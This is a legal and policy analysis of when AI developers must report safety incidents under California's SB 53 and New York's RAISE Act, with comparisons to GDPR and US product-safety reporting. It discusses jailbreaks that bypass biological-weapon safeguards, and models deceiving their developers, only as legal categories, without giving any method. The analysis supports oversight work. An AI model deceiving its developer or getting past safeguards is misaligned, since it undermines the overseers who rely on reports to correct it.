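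A developer could have argued that "controls" meant something narrower. SB 1047 and the earlier print of New York's bill use a different word, "safeguards", for measures that prevent a model from enabling critical harm. The only example in the controls item is about modifying the model, which suggests security measures around the weights. This argument has some merit, but "any technical or administrative controls" is broad language, and the example follows the word "including". thezvi read the New York definition broadly, as covering a failure in a company's safety protocols that makes the company more worried about the risk.

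SB 1047 also differed from New York's bill in requiring that an incident increase the risk. A researcher who finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer has arguably not increased any risk, because the weakness already existed and the company can now fix it. Posting the jailbreak text on social media does increase the risk. New York's bill required that the event provide evidence of an increased risk, and a private email can do that. Even so, a developer might have asked what the increase is measured against, particularly if its published assessment had already assumed that some jailbreaks would succeed.

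Suppose that a customer, after a two-hour conversation, gets the model to describe one step in making a toxin, and neither the customer nor the developer can reproduce it. A control has failed, but it would be hard to call the failure critical. One unrepeatable answer is also weak evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties. The developer could log this bypass without reporting it.

New York's item on unauthorised use might still have covered the one-off bypass, because it didn't require the failure to be critical. Almost any jailbreak breaks a company's terms of use, so only the requirement for evidence of increased risk would have excluded the bypass. The item would also have treated the same finding differently depending on who made it, since a stranger who jailbreaks the public chatbot is probably an unauthorised user, while a red-teamer under contract has permission. The controls item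 doesn't depend on who found the flaw.

| Event, with nobody hurt | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Current laws, on the narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed universal jailbreak that gives useful help with biological weapons | Probably reportable, with some doubt if only the developer knows | Very probably reportable | Not reportable |
| The same jailbreak, but the answers are wrong | Probably not | Probably not | Not reportable |
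| One-off bypass that nobody can repeat | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Not reportable |
| Theft of the model's weights | Reportable if it increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |

The old definitions would have left some of the same problems. Neither bill defined a "critical failure", so companies would have had to set that threshold themselves. If the researcher's text had got past one of several layers of safeguards, the developer could have said that its controls as a whole had held. SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It ruled out only other models covered by the bill as sources, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller company's chatbot. The present laws rule out any other foundation model. Both bills used the threshold of 10^26 operations, with a minimum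 training cost of $100 million for most models, so they too would generally not have covered a jailbreak of a cheaper or more efficient model.

### How SB 53's list came to require harm

Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025. The version before the committee in July omitted the item on failed controls but covered stolen weights whether or not anyone was hurt. At the hearing, the committee added a fifth kind of incident, which would occur when a model first reached a danger threshold set by its developer. According to the analysis, it made sense for developers to report these crossings because the bill would require them to publish their thresholds.

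By September, the new item was gone and the others were narrower.

| Kind of incident | Bill of 8 July 2025 | July committee amendments | Bill of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of weights | No injury required | No injury required | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or injury only |
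| Deception of the developer | No showing of risk required | No showing of risk required | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Not included | Included | Not included |

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists only two versions of the text after the July committee amendments, one dated 2 September and the other 5 September, so the injury requirement for stolen weights was added in one of them. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyzes the 2 September version, refers to reports of incidents "that have materialized". This may mean the requirement was already in that version, but the phrase is too vague to be sure.

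By July, SB 53 already had no item for failed controls, so the September changes made no difference to the Friday jailbreak. The fifth kind of incident might have covered some jailbreaks, but only by accident. For example, a researcher's transcripts could show that a model had reached a threshold because it was more capable than its developer had realised. If the developer already knew about the capability and was relying on refusals to contain it, a jailbreak would not have been the "first time" the model reached the threshold. But if the developer had set its threshold by the risk remaining after safeguards, a bad enough bypass could have crossed it.

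The definition of catastrophic risk changed as well. Lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50 widened it, but other changes narrowed it. The July bill included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law dropped assistance and added the condition on human oversight. The July bill also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law requires a single incident.

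The September analysis gives only a general reason for limiting the definition to incidents that "actually result in harm". It lists the limit among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the hearing on 11 September, according to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener said the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders and the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said they resulted from negotiations with both. Wiener didn't mention the incident definition when he went through the main changes for the committee, and nobody asked about it. The final amendments had gone into print late the previous week, and the committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

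The committee doesn't seem to have weighed New York's wording either. In both of its analyses, it said that the two bills define critical incidents similarly and treated the reporting deadline as the significant difference. But the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had just passed covered failed controls, and SB 53 did not. The public record therefore contains no argument that California should exclude safeguard failures in particular. California's legislature chose a narrower list as part of a larger compromise, and a court would still have to apply that list.

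Another September change removed a different way the state might have learned of a jailbreak. The July bill would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left out red-teamers and auditors. Outsiders can still report through the Cal OES portal, but the office is required to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

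### How New York changed its definition

Gluck says the amendments behind the rewritten RAISE Act align it more closely with SB 53. That would explain why New York dropped its item on failed controls, since California's list didn't have one. Dropping it doesn't show that anyone in New York thought the item was a bad idea, and there is a practical case for giving companies one definition to follow in both states.

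The rewritten law kept the older, stricter trigger. The 72-hour limit and the words "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" appeared in SB 1047 in 2024 and in the earlier print of New York's bill. That trigger suited a list of incidents that included failed controls, because a developer can often reach a reasonable belief about its own safeguards by testing them. Under the present list, the belief usually has to be about a death or injury outside the company, which the developer may be unable to check.

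New York's law, like California's, provides for the public to report incidents. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the state office must create a reporting mechanism for both developers and members of the public. The researcher could use it, but would find it as hard as the developer would to explain why a jailbreak that hurt no one qualifies.

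### Proposals to widen the duty in 2026

Many proposals for stronger reporting rules would not change whether the Friday jailbreak must be reported. OpenAI's August request to California, for example, concerned serious incidents during training and evaluation. Depending on what counts as serious, it could cover some findings by red-teamers who work on unreleased models, but not a stranger's jailbreak of a released model.

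Arnold and Llerena's recommendation on stolen models would largely restore what the SB 53 bill contained in July 2025, but would not apply to jailbreaks. Their broader case for earlier reporting, however, supports including serious bypasses. Better triage, one of the open choices in the Carnegie report, would help officials deal with jailbreak reports without requiring anyone to submit them. California's November recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

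The bills under discussion at the end of 2026 include the federal FRONTIER Act, a New York proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 and California's ASSURE Act (AB 1). To satisfy this view, a bill would have to make a safeguard failure reportable even if no one is injured, or define an incident by the risk it reveals. A shorter deadline, a higher fine or a lower compute threshold would not be enough by itself. A lower threshold would cover more models, but a jailbreak of one of them would still be reportable only if it fit the list of incidents.

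### The case against earlier reporting

The most practical objection is that there would be too many reports. People find jailbreaks constantly, and most of them are minor. If the law made "critical failures" reportable without defining them, a cautious company would report many bypasses that don't matter, because it could be fined for leaving one out. The June 2025 RAISE Act set the maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cal OES has to review every report from a developer, and DIGIT has barely begun to hire. When the attorney general was still due to run California's system, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle the reports and enforce the bill, even though the list of reportable incidents didn't include safeguard failures.

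Cal OES says SB 53 isn't meant to make companies report every cybersecurity incident, which reflects a similar concern about too many reports. That is a fair description of the law but a weak argument against a carefully limited amendment. A legislature could require reports only of bypasses that the developer has confirmed, that work across many requests and that give accurate help with a mass-casualty weapon. A one-off bypass would meet none of those conditions. No official figures show how many jailbreaks would meet all of them, so both sides are guessing how many reports such a rule would produce.

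Critics also worry that reporting takes people away from fixing the problem. In July and September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that even SB 53's 15 days left no flexibility to investigate, because a company might not know all the facts by then. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that SB 53's safety protocols would make developers spend time on hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". Its complaint was about planning documents, but it applies at least as well to reports of jailbreaks that have hurt nobody.

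thezvi found the burden argument hard to believe. The report that the June 2025 bill required, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out, was even shorter than today's. thezvi drafted a sample in two sentences and pointed out that 72 hours is a common standard for cybersecurity breaches. This is convincing about the writing. Deciding whether the event qualifies takes longer, because someone with the right expertise has to judge whether the model's answers would really help to make a weapon. In the first days, that may well be the same person who is needed to test the fix.

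Reports could also leak. A description of a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous in itself, and each extra copy could be stolen. The trade groups warned that poorly protected transparency requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". They were writing mainly about the regular risk summaries that companies send to Cal OES, but an unpatched jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker than most of those. They also cited the working group's advice that details of specific vulnerabilities should go first to those who can fix them. California's law lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports with others in government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to public safety and security.

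Much of this danger depends on what the report contains. A developer could file a short, plain statement that a single text defeats a named model's biological weapons safeguards, without including the text. Both states would already keep that statement out of public records. Knowing that such a jailbreak exists would still help an attacker until the flaw is fixed, which is a reason to send the details later and through a more secure channel.

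Finally, a duty that begins with harm is easier to apply, because whether someone has died is usually a question of fact, while the size of a risk is a judgement on which experts differ. The Chamber of Progress objected to liability based on what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done", and companies do need to know when they are breaking the law. But both states already require one such judgement about risk. A developer whose model deceives it must decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A similar test for a confirmed universal jailbreak would be no vaguer, and the developer would at least have a working jailbreak to test.

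## Two readings of when a developer has discovered an incident

Some outside reports describe an event that is clearly on the list, leaving a dispute over when the developer knew about it. Suppose the stranger's email about the nerve agent arrives on Monday 1 February 2027, a month after New York's law takes effect. Newspapers have already reported that sixty people are in hospital with serious injuries. The sender names a user account and pastes parts of a conversation in which one of the company's frontier models advised the attackers. All of it is true, but nobody at the company knows that yet. The ordinary reports would be due on the dates below, counting weekends and leaving aside the separate 24-hour duty.

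| If time starts when | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| the email arrives (Monday 1 February, 9 a.m.) | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Tuesday 16 February |
| a triage contractor reads it and rates it credible (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Thursday 4 February, 3 p.m. | Tuesday 16 February |
| a safety engineer finds the conversation in the company's logs (Tuesday, 11 a.m.) | Friday 5 February, 11 a.m. | Wednesday 17 February |
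| a chemist advises that the model's answers materially helped the attackers (Thursday, 4 p.m.) | Sunday 7 February, 4 p.m. | Friday 19 February |
| counsel and the head of safety conclude that this is a critical safety incident (Monday 8 February, 10 a.m.) | Thursday 11 February, 10 a.m. | Tuesday 23 February |

Under what might be called the confirmation reading, the reporting period starts when the developer has established that the incident happened, which is Thursday at the earliest and perhaps the following Monday. Under the credible-report reading, it starts when the developer has a report that a sensible person would take seriously, which is either the Monday the report arrives or Tuesday, after a brief inquiry.

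No lawyer or scholar appears to have argued for either reading in print. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives California's deadline as 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" but doesn't interpret the phrase. METR (2026) likewise writes in a summary of the frontier AI laws that developers have a limited time once they "discover the incident". The arguments for each reading are therefore mostly inferred from the wording and history of the two laws, though a few remarks by practising lawyers are relevant.

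### California: "discovering" an incident

SB 53 defines many terms but not "discovering." In ordinary speech, to discover something is to find out that it is true, so a farmer who has only heard a rumour of oil under his field has not discovered oil.

The rest of the section gives this argument some support. In the text that CounselStack reproduces, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident itself, but a developer may amend its report if it "discovers information about a critical safety incident" after filing. A stranger's email is information about an incident, so the legislature could have used that phrase if it had wanted the deadline to start with a tip. It is also hard for a developer to give the date and reasons that a report must contain when it has only an unverified claim.

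The bill's history also supports the later trigger. SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, had a reasonable-belief trigger, and SB 53 does not. By July 2025, SB 53's deadline already ran from "discovering" alone, according to Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. The analysis doesn't explain the change, but a court could reasonably infer that California chose a later trigger than the one in SB 1047.

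Ordinary usage also supports the credible-report reading, because people often discover things by being told. A homeowner can discover a leak when the downstairs neighbour reports it, before a plumber confirms it. The word "discovering" does not require the developer to find the incident on its own or to finish investigating it.

The argument from the report's contents is also weaker than it looks, because Cal OES must provide one reporting mechanism, with the same required items, for developers and members of the public. A hospital doctor who uses it must give "the reasons the incident qualifies" without being able to inspect a developer's logs. If the doctor can do that with limited knowledge, so can a developer, by writing that more than fifty people have serious injuries and that, if the email is accurate, its model gave the attackers expert help.

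The 15-day deadline also supports this reading. A short and plain statement takes an afternoon to write, so 15 days makes more sense if it includes time for some checking. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 seem to have understood it that way, since they complained that 15 days left no flexibility to investigate. They would have had little reason to complain if a company could finish its investigation before the period began. Opponents' fears are weak evidence of what a legislature meant, but the legislature kept both the 15 days and the word "discovering".

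Finally, the confirmation reading could undermine the purpose of the duty. Bennett writes that the reporting mechanism exists so that the state can follow the most serious events and deal with them "in a timely manner". SB 53 sets a deadline for the report but none for the investigation, so under this reading a slow investigation could delay the report indefinitely.

### Whether limitation cases help

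California courts have developed a large body of law on "discovery", but for limitation periods, which set how long someone has to bring a lawsuit. For fraud, section 338 of the Code of Civil Procedure starts a three-year period at "the discovery, by the aggrieved party, of the facts". That wording doesn't mention what the person should have known, but the courts have interpreted it to include a duty to inquire.

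In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a drug-injury case, the California Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing starts to run once a plaintiff suspects wrongdoing, or should suspect it. A plaintiff who suspects wrongdoing must then look for the facts. *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005) qualified this rule. If a reasonable investigation would not have uncovered the basis for a claim at first, the time limit starts to run when such an investigation would have uncovered it. Under *Jolly*, the reporting period for the nerve-agent email would seem to start on Monday, when the company has reason to suspect an incident. Under *Fox*, it would start after the day or so that a reasonable check of the logs takes.

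Neither case is likely to carry over to SB 53. In limitation law, the discovery rule helps plaintiffs by postponing a deadline that might otherwise have passed, and the duty to inquire stops them from abusing it. Under SB 53, discovery starts a duty to report, and a large developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A court would probably want clearer wording before penalising a company over something it merely ought to have known.

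The legislature has used such words elsewhere. Section 340.5 of the same code, on medical negligence, starts a one-year period when the patient discovers the injury or "through the use of reasonable diligence should have discovered" it. SB 53 has no similar wording, which matters when a developer avoids looking for incidents.

One rule from the limitation cases transfers more easily. Time runs from when the plaintiff knows the facts, even if the plaintiff doesn't understand their legal significance. By Thursday afternoon, the company in the example knows all the facts that make the attack a critical safety incident. It would have a weak argument that it discovered the incident only on the following Monday, when its lawyers agreed to call it one.

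A moderate version of the confirmation reading best fits the wording of California's law. The developer has to know that the event happened, but it doesn't need a finished investigation or a legal opinion. Discovery therefore probably falls between Tuesday, when the engineer finds the conversation, and Thursday, when the chemist explains how much it helped the attackers.

### New York: a "determination" or a "reasonable belief"

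The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) leaves less room for the confirmation reading, because the 72 hours will run from "a determination" that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The law's definitions section defines sixteen terms, but not determination or reasonable belief.

A determination sounds like a deliberate decision by someone with the authority to make it, which in the example happens on the second Monday. The text doesn't specify whose determination counts. Read literally, it could include a conclusion the police reached without telling the developer, but a company can hardly meet a deadline it doesn't know has begun. So the natural reading is that the developer makes the determination. If that were the only trigger, the company could influence its deadline by choosing when to hold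 the meeting.

The reasonable-belief trigger prevents this only if the deadline runs from whichever event comes first. A developer could argue that "or" gives it two ways to comply, so that a report within 72 hours of the determination is on time even if it had grounds for a reasonable belief a week earlier.

The grammar allows this, and another part of the same law gives it some support. In the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, Section 1428 requires large developers to renew their registration on any of several occasions, "whichever occurs earlier". Section 1422 has no such phrase, so a developer could argue that the drafters left it out on purpose.

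The argument would make the reasonable-belief trigger almost irrelevant, however, because a belief nearly always comes before a determination. A company could ignore the earlier date whenever it expected to make a determination later. The legislature's findings describe timely reporting as essential to keep public authorities promptly informed of emerging risks, and an optional early deadline would do little to achieve this. The earlier event is therefore the better starting point for the deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) seems to reflect this reading, since it describes New York's 72 hours as "based on a 'reasonable belief' standard" and doesn't mention a determination.

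This reading instead makes the determination trigger nearly redundant, which is a fair objection. The trigger would still have some use, because the date of a company's conclusion, recorded in a memo, is easier to prove in court than the hour at which the facts became sufficient. The trigger would also cover a company that correctly concluded, on thin evidence, that an incident had occurred.

### The governor's signing memo

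When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she issued a memo describing the changes she had agreed on with the legislature. Under those changes, according to the memo as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, developers would have to report within 72 hours "of having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. The memo didn't mention reasonable belief.

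That would have been a real change. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadline in the version she signed that day ran from "learning of" the incident, or from learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The amending bill of January 2026 replaced "learning of" with a determination, as the memo had indicated, but kept the reasonable-belief trigger. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

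The memo would not give a developer strong evidence that the two sides had agreed on determination as the only trigger. It briefly described a deal before its text had been introduced, and the legislature later passed a bill with both triggers. A court would start with the enacted words. The practical risk is that a compliance team may still be using a summary written in December. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison table from that time gives New York's deadline as "72 hours after determination", but the firm's later article, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, includes both triggers.

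The change from "learning of" to a determination still matters, because a company that reads an email about an incident has learned of it but has not yet determined that it occurred. The credible-report reading in New York therefore now depends entirely on the reasonable-belief trigger.

The memo also covered reports about models that an unaffiliated third party had modified. Such a report could describe "limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge", which suggests that the governor expected some developers to report before they knew all the facts. The enacted reporting section has no equivalent sentence, but nothing in it prevents a developer from stating what it doesn't know.

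### What a developer must reasonably believe

The belief must be that a critical safety incident has occurred. The engineer who reproduced the Friday jailbreak knows that the model's safeguards can fail, but has no facts suggesting that anyone has died or been hurt, or that the model has deceived the company. Knowing about the flaw does not amount to a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A well-founded fear that someone will soon misuse the flaw is also not enough, because the text refers to an incident that has already happened.

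The test appears to be objective. The reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish" a reasonable belief, so it can't postpone the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. But it must have learned such facts, and a developer that reads a stranger's unsupported accusation has learned only that the accusation was made.

How much more the company needs will depend on who sent the report and how much of it the company can corroborate. The belief also has to cover each part of the definition. In the nerve-agent case, the newspaper reports are evidence of the injuries. The pasted conversation, if it looks genuine, is some evidence that the model helped, and finding the same conversation in the logs on Tuesday is much better evidence. New York's 72 hours therefore most likely start on Tuesday at 11 a.m. The developer's best reply would be that an engineer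 can't tell expert advice from textbook chemistry, so the facts were not sufficient until the chemist read the answers on Thursday.

The two readings might produce almost the same deadline if the report came from a different sender. For example, if a detective wrote that police had seized a suspect's laptop, and attached the full conversation and a police chemist's opinion, the company could have a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred as soon as someone there read the message.

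Practising lawyers seem to expect New York's deadline to run during the investigation. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, predicted that companies may find 72 hours difficult because there is usually "lots of chaos" while they work out why and how something went wrong. This would be much less of a problem if the deadline started running only after they had worked it out. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to have procedures that can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the deadline. But both were giving practical advice, and neither interpreted the trigger.

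The reasonable-belief trigger has a gap when an outside report turns out to be false. The trigger determines when the developer must report, but the duty is still to report a "critical safety incident". Suppose the email is an elaborate hoax that supports a reasonable belief for a week. On a literal reading, there was never an incident, so the company broke no rule by staying silent. A developer that waits will therefore have reported late if the claim proves true, but probably has no liability under the reporting rule if it proves false. DIGIT might well argue that a reasonable belief creates its own duty to report, but the trigger's wording doesn't quite provide for one.

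### Filing early and amending later

Both laws allow but do not require a developer to file an amended report if it discovers more information after the first one. The option to amend is probably the best structural argument for the credible-report reading, because the legislatures must have expected some first reports to be incomplete. A developer that reports on Friday that it is still checking the chemistry can add the answer the following week.

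The provisions cover only new information about an incident, which assumes that there was one, and this limit helps the other reading. Neither reporting section has a procedure for withdrawing a report that was mistaken from the start, although a developer could presumably use an amendment to explain the mistake.

An early report also creates some legal risk. In New York, DIGIT must review every report from a developer and consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a careful early report that turns out to be wrong should be exempt. The right to amend makes it safer to file early but does not require it.

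### Whose knowledge counts

A frontier developer is usually a corporation, and a corporation knows things only through people. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. New York defines a "person" broadly enough to include companies and groups "acting in concert", but that doesn't settle whether a developer has learned what its contractor has read.

General agency law is a starting point for deciding what a company knows. Under section 2332 of California's Civil Code, a company has notice of whatever its agent has notice of and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court affirmed a similar presumption that a company knows what its agents learn while acting within their authority. Courts have used these rules mostly in private disputes, so applying them to SB 53 or the RAISE Act is an inference.

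On that basis, the triage contractor's knowledge probably counts from Monday afternoon. The company hired the contractor to receive such reports, so it would have a weak case for a later start if the contractor didn't pass on the email until Wednesday. A bug-bounty platform is harder to classify, and much would depend on its contract with the developer. If the platform assesses reports on the developer's behalf, it resembles the contractor. If it only hosts a form and forwards submissions, it is more like a postal service, and the developer may not learn of the incident until its own staff open the message.

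The safety engineer is an easier case, because finding out about incidents is part of the job. What the engineer sees in the logs can support the company's reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but it isn't a determination unless the company has authorized the engineer to make one. A sales representative who hears about the attack from a customer is further from the reporting process, and the answer may depend on whether company rules required the representative to tell someone.

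The company still knows the findings if they are sent to its counsel, because legal privilege protects communications between lawyer and client but not the underlying facts. In practice, counsel will often make the determination, which is one more reason for New York's additional trigger.

Knowledge may also be spread across a company. Before OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, several of its teams had seen separate signs of what the agents were doing. In the nerve-agent example, one employee might have read the email while another, investigating a suspicious account, had already found the conversation. It is uncertain whether the company knows of the incident before the two share what they have found. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions, and it allowed the jury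 to add together what different employees knew. Later courts have been cautious about that approach. Combining employees' knowledge fits "learning facts" better than "discovering" or "determination", which both suggest that someone has connected the facts.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance who handles these reports. Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that companies should set up internal escalation paths from "day one" that reach managers senior enough to ensure timely reporting. Large developers must also publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that promises there to escalate credible reports within a day can face a penalty for breaking that promise, even if it reported to the state on time. The promise can't change when the statutory deadline starts.

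New York's registration rules require a large developer to give DIGIT the names of three contacts responsible for receiving inquiries from government bodies. If DIGIT wrote to one of them about the poisonings, the company could hardly argue that the message had gone to the wrong person.

### Who could settle the question

DIGIT has the clearest power to settle when a developer has discovered an incident. Section 1429 authorises it to adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed". It could define a reasonable belief, give examples of sufficient facts, or specify when a contractor's knowledge becomes the developer's. It probably couldn't make confirmation the only trigger, because the statute also starts the deadline when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief. A rule that started the deadline when any email arrived would also be open to legal challenge, since a developer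 can receive a message without learning the facts in it.

Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, expects the Department of Financial Services, which includes DIGIT, to use its powers. He called the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". DIGIT is still small. In September, Governor Hochul announced the hiring of its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. He will oversee the law's introduction as deputy director, according to Spangler. As of early December 2026, less than a month before the duty takes effect, DIGIT did not appear to have issued any rule or guidance on the trigger.

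Cal OES seems to have much less power. The reporting section lets it adopt regulations designating a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that opts in would then follow the federal standard, including its trigger. DIGIT can also designate such a standard. But SB 53 gives Cal OES no general authority to interpret "discovering" by regulation, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out this contrast with New York. Cal OES could still publish its view informally, and developers would probably follow it, though a court wouldn't have to.

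Otherwise the courts will have to decide, mostly in cases that the attorneys general choose to bring. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law gives nobody else a right to sue over a violation, so a victim of the nerve-agent attack couldn't sue under it to have a court decide when the company knew. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, EconoTimes reported. A developer might also bring the question to court by challenging a DIGIT rule.

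Cases about reports filed a few days late seem likely to settle, in which case no court would interpret the words. California's legislature could resolve the question more directly for its own law by defining "discovering", and the state's November proposals to expand incident reporting are an opportunity to do so.

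## How other reporting laws treat a warning from outside

Hospitals, treadmill makers and hotel-booking sites must report certain events within a fixed time, and they often first hear of those events from a customer or a researcher. The laws requiring these reports use terms close to "discovering" and "reasonable belief". Regulators have had to decide, sometimes in penalty cases, how much a company may check a warning before its deadline starts.

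### Becoming "aware" under EU data protection law

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its national regulator within 72 hours of "having become aware of it", where feasible. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights at risk are exempt. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, considers an organisation aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023).

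An outside tip may not meet that standard. After hearing from an individual, a news outlet or another source, the organisation may briefly investigate whether a breach has occurred, and it doesn't count as aware in the meantime. The investigation has to start as soon as possible and only has to reach reasonable certainty, since a more detailed inquiry can follow. If the organisation is slow to act and the tip turns out to be true, the regulator can treat the delay as a failure to report. The organisation is aware straight away if the tip leaves nothing to investigate, such as when a stranger who received a customer's data by mistake sends proof.

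The guidelines don't define "short" in hours or days. Mauricio Tavares, who commented on the draft, asked whether it meant a day, a week or a month, but the final version kept the phrase. The best indication is an example in the annex, in which a customer phones a bank to report receiving someone else's statement, and the bank finishes its investigation within 24 hours. The EDPB expects longer checks only in exceptional cases.

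The EDPB (2025) advises organisations with limited information to send an initial notification within the 72-hour deadline and add to it as they investigate. They can also report late if they give reasons for the delay, an exception that New York's 72-hour rule lacks.

### Two fines for slow reports

Twitter's case began with a bug bounty. On 26 December 2018, a contractor that assessed bug reports for the company received one about its Android app. If a user with a protected account changed their email address, the account became unprotected. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company* gives the dates that followed:

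| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2018 | The contractor sends its assessment to Twitter Inc., the American company |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. starts its security review |
| 3 January | Twitter Inc. recognises a potential personal data breach |
| 4 January | Staff open an incident ticket but leave out the data protection officer |
| 7 January | Twitter's Irish company, which is legally responsible for the data, learns of the breach |
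| 8 January | The Irish company reports it |

The Irish company argued that it had reported within a day of becoming aware. EDPB guidance partly supported this, because an organisation normally becomes aware of a breach when the firm processing data on its behalf tells it. The Irish Data Protection Commission decided that the company ought to have been aware by 3 January at the latest, which made the report two days late. It also rejected the excuse that three of the four days lost after 29 December were holidays. The Commission fined the company €450,000, partly for poor records of the breach, and the Dublin Circuit Court confirmed the fine in October 2021, according to the Commission's *Confirmation of Fine* (2021).

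A developer that outsources triage could cite this case against starting the deadline on receipt, since the regulator didn't count from the day the contractor received the report. But the words "at the latest" allow for an earlier date, and the case weakens the position of a company whose compliance team learns of a report late because colleagues forgot to pass it on.

Booking.com argued instead that it had nothing useful to report until its investigation was over. In December 2018, telephone scammers persuaded hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates to reveal their log-in details and gained access to the data of 4,109 guests, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. The company received emails about suspicious messages on 8, 13 and 20 January 2019. It finished investigating on 4 February and told the Dutch regulator on 7 February.

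The regulator decided that the emails of 8 and 13 January together contained enough information. Mayer Brown's *Booking.com fined by Dutch data protection authority for delays in reporting* (2021) explains that, in the regulator's view, the company should have known by 13 January that a breach had in all likelihood occurred, and it could have reported in stages. The report was therefore 22 days late, and the fine was €475,000. The Record's *Booking.com fined €475,000 for reporting data breach too late* quotes a spokesperson who admitted that staff had not escalated the matter fast enough.

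So an outsider's email can start the 72 hours without any confirmation from inside the company. Critics worry that this will add to regulators' workloads. In its comments on related guidelines, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-backed think tank, relayed a warning that organisations might report every incident as soon as they had minimal awareness of it, including ones below the legal threshold, to avoid a fine for misjudging it.

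The guidelines require much less when nobody has exploited a flaw. In another EDPB example, a web-hosting company finds a coding error that lets any user open any other user's account details. If there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the error, a reportable breach may not have occurred, although the affected organisations would probably have to record it. The Friday jailbreak closely resembles this example because it has no known victim.

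### Attributed knowledge in US product safety law

American product safety law treats unexploited flaws more strictly. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product either has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In part 1115 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the CPSC (2019) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

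If the information isn't clearly reportable, the firm can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A firm that wants longer has to show that the extra time is reasonable. After those ten days, the CPSC treats the firm as knowing everything a diligent investigation would have found. The 24 hours start earlier if the firm's inquiries turn up enough to conclude that the information is reportable.

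Under the CPSC's rules, the firm has the information once it reaches any official or employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The information should ordinarily reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within five working days after that. The CPSC also assumes that the firm knows what it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints (constructive knowledge).

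If these rules applied to the nerve-agent email, the engineer's discovery on Tuesday at 11 a.m. would probably make the report due at 11 a.m. on Wednesday. If an employee understood the email but did nothing about it, the five days for passing it on and the ten for investigating would end on Tuesday 23 February, allowing for weekends and Presidents' Day, and the report would be due the next day. A firm therefore has more time while it is still looking for evidence than after it finds some, but it can't postpone the deadline forever by doing nothing.

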